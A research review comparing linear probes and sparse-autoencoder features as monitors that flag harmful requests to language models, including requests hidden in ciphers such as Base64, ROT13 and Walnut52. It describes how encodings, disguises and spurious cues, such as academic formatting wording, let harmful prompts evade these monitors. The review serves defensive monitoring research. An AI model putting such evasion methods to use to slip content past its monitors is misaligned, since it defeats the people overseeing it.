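The probe did worst on Walnut52, even though two of the ciphers it was trained on differ from Walnut52 only in their alphabets. If unfamiliar ciphers were the main difficulty, the probe should have done worse on Keyed Polybius than on Walnut52. One possible reason is that the Walnut52 model reads its own cipher less reliably, but the published results don't test this.

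Both prompted monitors beat the probe on Walnut52 and Keyed Polybius but did much worse on StartSpeak and EndSpeak. Both were prompted to look for encoded content, and Claude was also prompted to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. Claude had to answer in a single word, so it is unlikely to have worked out a random substitution alphabet first. It more likely rejected the text because it was encoded, which would explain why its scores were perfect on text that looks encoded and poor on text that doesn't.

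A monitor can therefore get a perfect score on several of these ciphers without using the meaning of any request, and the same could be true of the probe.

### Whether the probe responds to harm or to the cipher

The published procedure trains and tests the probe on harmful prompts sent to models that use a cipher and harmless prompts sent to models fine-tuned for harmless tasks. None of the harmless prompts are in a cipher. Youstra and colleagues leave "benign usage of a harmful fine-tune undefined", so CIFR gives no false positive rate for ciphered text.

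The probe could separate the two groups by their content, by the presence of a cipher or by the model that processed the text. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which may alter its activations in a recognisable way regardless of the message's content. The table shows how three ideal probes would respond.

| Message | Model | Probe for harm | Probe for ciphers | Probe for models that use ciphers |
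|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain text | Harmless fine-tune | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Harmful, in a cipher | Cipher fine-tune | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Harmless, in a cipher | Cipher fine-tune | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Harmless, plain text | Cipher fine-tune | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The published procedure covers only the first two rows, where all three probes behave identically.

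The EndSpeak result rules out the possibility that the probe detects only strange strings of characters. But the probe's training data included StartSpeak, which also hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A model that has learned such a cipher may well represent the presence of a hidden message, and the probe could be responding to that.

Tests on harmful requests in plain English would help show whether a probe detects harm, because a probe that detected only ciphers would miss them. Youstra and colleagues describe sending such requests to the harmless fine-tuned models, but they don't report the results separately. Even a probe that caught these requests might also respond to ciphers, because a linear probe can respond to two properties at once. Suppose harm and a cipher each add 1 to a probe's score, and the probe flags any message that scores above 0.5. It would flag harmful plain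 text (a score of 1) and harmful ciphered text (2) but not harmless plain text (0), and it would also flag every harmless ciphered message (1).

Probes may learn shortcuts of this kind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful inputs in plain language. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training data, but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The paper attributes the drop to probes learning superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

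Researchers could settle the question by encoding harmless prompts in each cipher, sending them to the model that reads that cipher and applying the existing probe with its threshold unchanged. The harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in length and phrasing, so that the probe can't separate them by style. Sending harmless plain text to the same models would show whether the probe responds to the fine-tuning itself. If none of 200 harmless ciphered prompts triggered the probe, researchers could be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 1.5%.

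If the probe failed this control, researchers could add harmless ciphered messages to its training data so that the presence of a cipher no longer predicts the label. They could then test the probe again on a new cipher.

The importance of the missing control depends on the monitor's purpose. A company that discovers a customer's model answering harmful requests in a cipher may be willing to block all ciphered messages to that model, so Youstra and colleagues had a practical reason to leave harmless use of the cipher undefined. A service for the general public would have to let through harmless ciphered messages, such as spoilers in ROT13.

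### Adding ciphers to the training data

Youstra and colleagues also varied the probe's training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited ability to detect harmful requests in new ciphers. Adding ASCII codes improved detection greatly, and adding further ciphers improved it by smaller amounts.

They conclude that the model represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on the particular cipher. However, every ASCII example in the probe's training data was a harmful request, so the probe could have learned to treat ciphers as harmful, which would produce the same result. Their statement that "the model quickly adapts to the concept of ciphers" fits this explanation at least as well as their own.

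The size of the original weakness is also unclear. The accuracy scale on the chart of these results starts at 93%, so the plain-text probe appears to have done fairly well overall. But if that average includes harmless prompts, the probe could still have missed many harmful ones. For example, if a tenth of the test prompts were harmful requests in ciphers, a probe could miss 60% of them and still be 94% accurate.

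### The same text before and after a model can read it

Comparing models that can and can't read the same cipher gives better evidence that probes can respond to content. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations about biological weapons. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to five ciphers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

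The original model could not read the ciphers, and the probes' AUCs on them were between 0.57 and 0.67, not far above chance. After fine-tuning taught the model to read the ciphers, the AUCs rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The best probe's AUC on plain text was 0.999.

The ciphered text was the same before and after the model learned the cipher, so a probe that only recognised strange-looking text should not have improved. However, the probes' training data was not strictly plain text, because it included attacks that disguised the model's output.

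Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojan-Speak* that probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on models that could not read a cipher and reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on models that could. This supports the result but isn't an independent replication, since the two studies share several authors and some probe designs.

Transfer between languages fits the same pattern. He et al. trained one probe only on English conversations and another on the same number of conversations in several languages. On non-English text, the English-only probe did almost as well (AUC 0.9966) as the multilingual one (0.9974), presumably because the model could already read the other languages in the test.

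An operator should therefore attach the probe to the model that will answer the request. A probe on a smaller model would use less computing power, but it would fail on any cipher that the smaller model can't read, even if the larger model reads it easily.

### Harmful intent or just a dangerous topic

High AUCs on ciphered text don't show that a probe can detect harmful intent, because it may only detect the topic. He et al. found clear signs of this in plain text. They wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that contained words associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, as did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most probes also raised false alarms on questions about a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

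He and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by changing how the probe combines its scores. The probe averages the scores over every run of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest results, so a single alarming word has less influence. They also added a training penalty for isolated high scores in harmless conversations.

Their design, SC-TopK, improved detection but didn't solve the problem. The score they used is a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because an operator could not tolerate more false alarms than that. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 96.0% when the harmless examples were mostly ordinary chats, but only 68.3% on a collection of biology conversations, some harmful and some not.

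The control for CIFR should include harmless messages on dangerous topics as well as cake recipes, because a probe that correctly passes a ciphered recipe might still flag a student's ciphered question about how vaccines work.

### Why plain-text training was enough in one study but not the other

Sel and colleagues trained a probe only on plain text and found that it worked on ciphers, whereas Youstra and colleagues found that training on plain text was not enough. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

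The most obvious difference is that Sel and colleagues reported AUC, while Youstra and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. If a cipher lowers all of a probe's scores, the probe can have a high AUC and still miss most harmful messages at a threshold chosen on plain text, as in the earlier Base64 example. Adding one cipher to the training data could correct this by shifting the threshold or reducing the weight on whatever lowers the scores.

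The probes in *Trojan-Speak* also used the residual stream from every layer and combined scores across tokens, whereas the CIFR probe used one layer and one token. If the model finishes decoding a message in a different layer from the one where it usually represents plain text, a probe that uses every layer is more likely to detect the content.

The range of harm differs too. Sel and colleagues trained their probes to separate questions about hazardous biology from general exam questions. A probe can do much of this by recognising that a question is about biology, although Sel and colleagues also ran a test against harmless biology. CIFR's test requests cover many kinds of harm, which have less in common than questions about one subject.

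Finally, the harmless test messages in *Trojan-Speak* appear to be in ciphers too, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If so, a probe that treats every ciphered message as harmful gains nothing on that test, whereas it would score 100% on CIFR's ciphered prompts. Part of the benefit that Youstra and colleagues got from adding a cipher may therefore be specific to their benchmark.

The difference in measure seems enough to explain much of the disagreement. Researchers could check this by calculating the AUC of the plain-text CIFR probe on harmful and harmless messages in the same cipher. A high AUC would mean the probe already ranked the messages correctly and only its threshold was wrong.

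### A hundred directions that predict harm

Youstra and colleagues also tested whether the probe depends on a single direction in the model's activations. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from every activation and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this for 500 directions. The AUC on held-out prompts stayed almost unchanged for about the first 100 removals and above chance until around the 300th.

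They conclude that harmfulness occupies many dimensions and warn that any single probe could miss some of them. But one property can produce several directions, so the model need not have 100 separate concepts of harm. Suppose harmful content raises one entry of the activation by 2 and another by 1. A probe might use only the first entry. After researchers remove it, a new probe can use the second. Each activation in this model has 8,192 entries, so a single property could affect many of them.

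The missing control also affects this result, because the harmful and harmless groups differ in cipher, fine-tuning and prompt source as well as in harmfulness. Each of these differences could account for some of the directions.

To check whether the model uses these directions, Youstra and colleagues pushed its activations along them while it answered questions. Strong pushes sometimes made it answer a question about hacking that it would normally refuse, but did not meaningfully change its answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity. In the published examples, pushing hard along the first direction weakened the refusal whether the push was positive or negative. If the direction simply represented harm, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Large pushes of any kind may disrupt refusals, and pushing equally hard along random directions would test this.

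The repetition is useful for monitoring, whatever its cause. If a cipher disturbs the activation along one direction, other directions may still carry the signal, so a monitor that combines several is likely to be more reliable than one that uses only one.

### Implications for SAE features

None of these studies tested SAE features. However, the results from He and colleagues and Sel and colleagues suggest that a direction learned mostly or entirely from plain text still separates harmful from harmless content in a cipher the model can read. The information an SAE feature would need is therefore probably present, which makes shared features for harmful content more plausible.

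A probe that works on ciphered text doesn't guarantee a shared feature. Dictionary B, from the earlier example, has a separate feature for each combination of content and encoding. A probe that measures only the content would give the plain and ciphered versions of a text the same score, but the plain-text feature would not activate on the ciphered version. A feature can also fail to activate on ciphered text because another feature absorbs the content there.

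As with Serbian Cyrillic, a probe on the same activations could show whether the SAE is the reason a feature doesn't activate. If the probe also fails, the first thing to check is whether the model can read the cipher.

The many directions in CIFR suggest that an SAE could also split the signal for harm among many features, which is another reason for a monitor to combine several features. The best place to attach the SAE is also uncertain. Probes from He et al. worked better on attention or MLP outputs than on the residual stream, by up to 12 percentage points on their low-false-positive measure. Public SAEs such as Gemma Scope 2 cover all three locations, so researchers could compare them.

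The missing control would matter even more for choosing SAE features. If researchers ranked features by how well they separated CIFR's harmful and harmless prompts, a surface feature that fires on any ciphered text could come near the top.

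## Sparse autoencoder features compared with plain probes as monitors

A linear probe can already flag harmful messages from a model's activations. A monitor made from SAE features is worth building only if it catches more of these messages, needs fewer labelled examples or gives its operator information that a probe can't. Several studies have compared the two directly, almost always on unencoded text, with conflicting results about which is better.

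### Three ways to build a monitor

The simplest monitor uses one labelled feature. An operator who wants to catch requests for burglary plans looks for a feature labelled "burglary", runs the SAE on a set of harmless messages and chooses a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The monitor then flags any new message in which the feature's highest value is above the threshold. The operator can set this up without harmful examples but needs them to measure the miss rate.

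In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, comparing a feature's value with a threshold is the same calculation as a linear probe, and only the origin of the weights differs. Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, so the probe should do better on text that resembles those examples. They hope the feature depends less on the examples' accidental properties than the probe does.

A sparse classifier combines a few features and does need labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs in four steps:

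1. Run the labelled texts through the model and the SAE, and record each feature's value at the last token.
2. For each feature, subtract its average value on harmless texts from its average on harmful ones, and ignore the sign.
3. Keep the k features with the largest differences. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used 16 or 128.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those features into a probability of harm.

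Suppose the burglary feature averages 3.0 on harmful texts and 0.1 on harmless ones, while a feature for question marks averages 0.2 on harmful texts and 1.5 on harmless ones. The differences are 2.9 and 1.3, so the classifier may keep both features and count question marks as evidence that a text is harmless. An operator can notice this in the list of selected features and remove the question-mark feature, but couldn't notice it from the weights of an ordinary probe.

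The third design fits a classifier to the whole dictionary. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) added an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights, which pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summed each feature's values over all tokens, then binarised the total by recording only whether it exceeded 1. Binarisation would need care with encoded text because the total grows with the number of tokens. A stray value of 0.15 on every token adds up to 0.45 over the three tokens of "Stay here!" but to 1.35 over the nine tokens of its Base64 version, so the feature would count as present only in the Base64 version.

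The designs also differ in how much computation they need. Activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 entries, so a probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token. One JumpReLU feature needs the same number, since the monitor can skip the rest of the dictionary. Computing all 131,000 features in a dictionary takes about 470 million multiplications, or roughly 5% of what the model uses per token. A million features would take about 40%.

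### Accuracy on familiar text

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most relevant test of a single feature. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with added text and put some harmful wording inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage.

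A linear probe at layer 20 separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.0) on both the training data and similar validation data. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Smith and colleagues used the correct answers to find that feature, so an operator choosing a feature by its label alone could not have done better on the same data. This is strong evidence against single-feature monitors, at least for a concept as broad as harmful intent. A single feature might work better for a narrower concept, such as burglary.

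Combining features improved the sparse classifiers a lot. With five or more features, they performed almost as well as the probe on familiar data, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training set.

These SAEs were trained on activations from general text, which might have put them at a disadvantage on chat prompts. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on conversations, which closed about half the gap between the SAEs and the probe. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better than fine-tuning.

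Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more widely, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and asked whether adding SAE classifiers would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. For each task, they selected the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Selecting by test score could have made SAEs appear to help just because they added more variants to try.

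With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The choice among eight SAE designs made little difference. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

In the same study, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs reduce the need for labels, since SAE training has already found meaningful directions and a classifier might need only a few examples to pick the right ones. They found no average benefit from adding SAEs at any training set size they tried, from 2 to 1,024 examples. They also found none when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Unlike a trained classifier, a single labelled feature can still be used without training examples.

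### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Researchers expected SAEs to have the best chance of outperforming plain probes on text unlike the training data, and encoded messages are an extreme example of such text. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe, and therefore to transfer better.

The test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two disguises and two harmless tasks absent from training. The probe's AUC was 0.999. The sparse classifiers had nearly matched the probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on these prompts, although the best single feature from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the probe in some cases.

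One reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a second linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. From a starting AUC of 0.999, the larger drop means the probe ranks about 49 pairs in 1,000 wrongly instead of 1. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced this drop only to 0.039.

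The loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. This suggests that an SAE that reconstructs ordinary requests well enough for detection may still lose the signal for harm when the same requests are written in a form that was rare in its training data, such as a cipher. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on ciphered prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes usually performed better on unfamiliar text. They used eight test sets that differed from the training data, three of them in language. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English and did not fire on the French.

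The label for this feature was "mentions of living rooms", so an operator couldn't have told from it that the feature would miss the French phrase. The example fits Karne's finding that a label doesn't show the languages or scripts in which a feature fails. It doesn't prove that Gemma lacks a shared representation of living rooms, since another feature could have fired on the French phrase.

### Toxicity in several languages

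Gallifant and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using toxic messages in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They binarised all the features of Gemma Scope SAEs and trained a logistic regression on one language at a time. The table gives their F1 scores for Gemma-2-9B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

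| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Loss | Shared features among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.085 | about 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.158 | about 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.235 | about 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.264 | about 2 |

The last column, calculated from the published Jaccard overlaps, compares the 20 most important features of the English classifier with those of the classifier trained on the test language. The more of these features the two classifiers shared, the less performance the English classifier lost. The order was the same for the chat version of the model. Shared features would produce this pattern, but four languages are too few to establish that they did.

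However, the English classifier did far better on Russian than on German, even though German is much closer to English. The texts in each language also differ in content, and annotators may have used different thresholds for toxicity. When Gallifant and colleagues used translated inputs, the German score was 0.708, almost the same as the 0.710 without translation. If the language itself had caused most of the loss, translating the texts into English should have recovered much of it.

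The experiment therefore shows that a toxicity classifier using SAE features can transfer to another language, but it can't separate the effect of language from differences between the datasets. Karne's matched sentences avoid this problem. A test with ciphers would too, because researchers could encode the same English messages and keep the labels.

These results also show little advantage for SAE features over probes. In the multilingual tests at layer 20, the features scored 0.794 and a probe on the last token's activation scored 0.792. The probe led at layer 9, 0.772 to 0.759, and the two were nearly equal at layer 31. When Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of training data, they reported a larger lead for features, with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 against 0.80–0.85. But the features came from every token in the message and the probe used only one, so some of that lead may come from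 pooling across tokens.

### The comparison that included Base64

Only the study by Bricken and colleagues included encoded text. They trained classifiers on synthetic data to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The classifiers used the middle layer of two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, the latter with an SAE of a million features. The SAEs' training data included extra biology text.

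One test set consisted of existing synthetic prompts converted into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and Base64. On this set, the classifier trained on SAE features reached an AUC of 0.96 and the one trained on raw activations reached 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts.

This is the best available evidence that SAE features could have an advantage on encoded text. It also avoids the main weakness of CIFR because the converted set included harmless prompts. However, this helps only if the harmful and harmless prompts received the same mix of encodings.

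But the published figure covers the whole mixture, so the features' entire lead could come from Korean and Hebrew, with no improvement over the probe on Base64. An AUC also doesn't give the miss rate at a threshold chosen on plain text. Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE on extra biology data and found that this improved results on the synthetic data. An operator who monitors for many kinds of harm could not add extra training data for every subject. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

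In Claude 3 Sonnet, features did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on the human-written one. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt gave the best results on synthetic data, while using the last token worked better on human-written data. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum leaves about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token, which gives a classifier more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic text.

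### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Task | Pooling for the SAE | Pooling for the probe | Better on unfamiliar text | Encoded text included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Biological weapons | Maximum or last token | Maximum or last token | SAE on the translated and encoded set; probe, slightly, on human-written prompts | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Maximum or a fixed token | Maximum or a fixed token | Probe | No |
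| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Last token in the main tests | Last token in the main tests | Usually the probe | No |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Mainly toxicity across languages | Sum over all tokens | Last token | About level | No |

Pooling explains a good part of the disagreement, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed on 60 of their tasks. An SAE classifier that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised that to 19.6%, which seemed to be a real advantage for SAEs.

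However, the comparison was unfair because the standard methods still used only the last token. Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens does not work well for raw activations. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a probe adds the two entries. Each token scores 1, but the maximum of each entry gives (2, 2), which scores 4, even though neither token had activations close to that. This is less of a problem for SAE features because each is supposed to have its own meaning.

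Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probe a better way to use the whole text. Their attention-pooled probe learns two sets of weights, q and v. With x_t for the activation at token t, its score is

Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

The weights q set how much each token counts, and v measures the property of interest. If three tokens have q-scores of 0, 0 and 3, the last one gets 91% of the weight. If their v-scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 2, the text scores about 1.83, compared with 0.77 for a plain average. When the researchers could also choose this probe, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%.

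This weakens but doesn't overturn the positive results from Gallifant and colleagues and from Bricken and colleagues, since neither used an attention-pooled probe. The Base64 result may hold against a stronger baseline, but nobody appears to have tried one. The flexibility of an attention-pooled probe could matter even more for encoded text, because the useful token might be anywhere in a long Base64 string.

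Where a model stores the information also affects the comparison. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from pooling and suggest that Gemma gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn. A probe at that position already has most of the information it needs. Pooling may help more with topics mentioned at scattered points in a prompt.

The studies also differ in their choice of tasks. If SAEs outperform plain probes on only a small share of tasks, a study of one task may happen to pick one of those, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation for Bricken and colleagues' positive result. The kind of unfamiliar text also matters, because a method that works on new disguises may still fail on a new alphabet. Smith and colleagues changed the disguises around a request, Gallifant and colleagues changed its language, and Bricken and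 colleagues changed its language or encoding.

The studies also used one or a few layers, which may not be the ones where a model finishes decoding a cipher. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety and language identity become entangled, uses SAEs for every layer of three chat models. To check this, researchers could compare the same SAEs with probes at each layer on ciphered requests.

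On balance, an operator who wants the highest detection rate should start with a probe. The evidence for this is strong on plain text and new disguises. On encoded text, the evidence for either method is weak because it comes from one mixed test set, on which the SAE happened to do better.

### Finding unknown problems

Defenders of SAEs reply that classification is the wrong test. Because an SAE learns its features without labels, it might find a problem that nobody thought to test for.

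Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related objection in the discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce sparse classifiers that transfer better than probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on a small set of concepts, not the quality of the SAE. Smith and colleagues accept that the result has several possible explanations. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, the SAE may have failed to learn it, or the SAE may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones. They still count the result against SAEs because people care about detecting harmful intent.

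Both positions are reasonable, but the second matters more for a safety monitor, because an operator needs to catch harmful messages whatever the reason the monitor misses them. The defence is more useful as a claim about other jobs an SAE could do, and the same studies contain some evidence on those.

SAEs did help researchers find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their two collections fired on question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers. They doubt they would have found the question mark problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. The correction probably helped the probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed.

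Bricken and colleagues found a similar cue, a feature for academic formatting instructions such as word limits, which had a large weight towards "harmless" in their SAE-based classifier. The feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. They then added wording that activated the feature to 300 harmful prompts, producing 900 altered versions. The SAE-based classifier and the one trained on raw activations both judged almost all of these harmless. Wording chosen by inspecting the raw-activation classifier had much less effect. Inspecting the SAE features therefore revealed a serious weakness in both classifiers.

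Methods other than SAEs can sometimes find the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues found one SAE feature that told human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Its highest scores also tended to be on punctuation, so the researchers could have found the problem without an SAE.

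In another task, a feature from an SAE with a million features often fired on sentences in a well-known grammar test that annotators had marked as correct but that looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the single feature beat both the sparse classifier and the ordinary probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. But an ordinary probe could also identify many of the suspicious sentences.

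A stricter test is whether understanding the features leads to a better monitor. Marks considers it fair to test SAEs by letting people include or exclude features according to their meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. The model ranked a classifier's eight features by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for another. Much larger losses remained, and the features left in the classifier still failed on the new text even though they were relevant.

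Bricken and colleagues had less success when they removed the academic-formatting feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic sets, where the cue predicted the label, and did not change on human-written prompts. Knowing about a misleading cue is useful, but deleting one feature may not remove the cue, since the classifier can recover it from other features.

SAEs also have a mixed record at finding unknown problems in models, as opposed to datasets. In the search for a hidden objective described earlier, they did not reliably help the AI agents. SAEs seem convenient for suggesting possible problems, which researchers then have to check by other means.

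An SAE could be useful for checking the training data of a probe meant for encoded text. Before trusting a probe trained on CIFR, researchers could list the SAE features that best separate CIFR's harmful prompts from its harmless ones. If features for ciphers came near the top, the probe had probably learned to detect ciphers. Smith and colleagues note that the SAE does not have to belong to the monitored model, because the problem is in the data. Another model's SAE would reveal a surface cue such as Base64 even if that model could not read the message.

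The remedy would not need an SAE. Another argument for SAEs, from the discussion of the DeepMind results, is that they let researchers remove a known cue without examples that separate it from the property they want to detect. This can be useful when such examples are hard to collect, but for ciphers they are easy to make, because a short program can encode any number of harmless messages.

### Readable alarms

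A probe gives an operator a score, and an SAE can also show which features produced it. Bricken and colleagues took this furthest with decision trees, which classify text by checking whether particular features fired, one after another. A simplified tree used three features: dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. A reviewer can follow such a tree step by step. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but those built on features did better than those built on raw activations.

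The explanation is only as accurate as the feature labels. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That label would mislead an operator who saw it next to an alarm, even though the feature was working well.

Better catalogues may reduce this problem. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a set of SAEs and published explanations and evaluations for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They also introduced a measure that identifies promising SAEs before their features are explained, and cut the cost of the explanations by 55%. Such a catalogue makes it much easier to find candidate features for a monitor, but it doesn't establish how many harmful messages they would catch, and each would still need testing on encoded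 text.

Readable features also don't capture everything a classifier might use. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the full activations. They suspect that the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty leaves a remnant of each feature in the residual. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding the residual's prediction closed the gap, but an operator can't interpret what the residual contributes.

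### Probes in production

Production systems have to check every message, so they favour methods that add little computation. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), a defence against attempts to get prohibited help from its models, uses an activation probe as its first stage. Based on their results, Smith and colleagues expect that developers could use linear probes in many ways to monitor frontier models with little computation, and their team has made basic SAE research a lower priority.

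An SAE could still help people review the messages that a probe flags. If the probe flagged 1% of messages, running a dictionary of 131,000 features on only those would add about 0.05% to the total computation, assuming that they are of ordinary length and that the system has kept their activations. The reviewer could then see which features fired on a message that looks like a random string of letters. If a burglary feature fired, the reviewer would know what to look for when decoding the text. If only Base64 features fired, the reviewer would have reason to suspect that the probe had reacted to the encoding.

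This arrangement can't catch messages that the probe misses, because the SAE never runs on them. To look for them, an operator could also run the SAE on a small random sample of unflagged messages and decode any in which a feature for harmful content fires.

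## How a feature that works in tests can fail as an alarm

An operator might choose a feature because it did well on a few hundred test texts, then rely on it for millions of messages that nobody reads. Even with a good label and a good test score, the feature can fail in use. It may miss some cases its label covers, the SAE may discard the content it needs, or the test result may have been luck. Later changes to the model can also break it, and people can deliberately evade it. Even a feature without these problems produces mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare enough.

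### Similar texts on which a feature stays silent

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature misses texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated the feature and had the model write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They did not use feature labels, because a feature that fails to match its label may only have a bad label.

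The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with very accurate labels, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the generated texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check that these texts were fair tests, human raters compared 62 of the missed ones with the original passages, without knowing which were generated. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that had activated the feature, so the misses came from the features rather than from flaws in the generated texts.

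Absorption causes some of these misses, and features in larger dictionaries also miss more often. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million, so the average miss rate roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in sensitivity in seven SAE designs. But an operator may need a large dictionary to find a feature for a rare kind of harm.

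A monitor would probably have higher miss rates than these. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their passages after shortening. This excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, and a feature for planning burglaries could easily be among those excluded. They also counted any value above zero as firing, whereas a monitor would use a higher threshold. Their new texts closely resembled the old ones. Miss rates were 21% to 30% on Karne's Serbian sentences, where the language changed as well.

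The method would be easy to adapt to ciphers. An operator could generate several hundred texts from a feature's examples, encode each in ROT13 and Base64, and compare the feature's miss rates on the plain and encoded versions at the monitor's real threshold.

### Content that the reconstruction leaves out

If no feature covers some content, that content ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, where a monitor that reads only features can't detect it.

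Explained variance measures how much of the variation in a model's activations an SAE's reconstruction preserves. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured it on several kinds of text for two SAEs. They trained one for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and took the other, for Llama-3.1-8B, from a public collection called Llama Scope.

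| Text | Qwen SAE | Qwen SAE with add-on | Llama SAE | Llama SAE with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

The Qwen SAE reconstructed Russian text with a large loss, but the Llama SAE had almost none, so an unfamiliar script doesn't always cause poor reconstruction. Both reconstructed chemistry text poorly. ROT13 and Base64 are rarer online than Russian, which is a reason to expect larger losses, but the two SAEs differed so much on Russian that an operator would have to measure the loss for each SAE.

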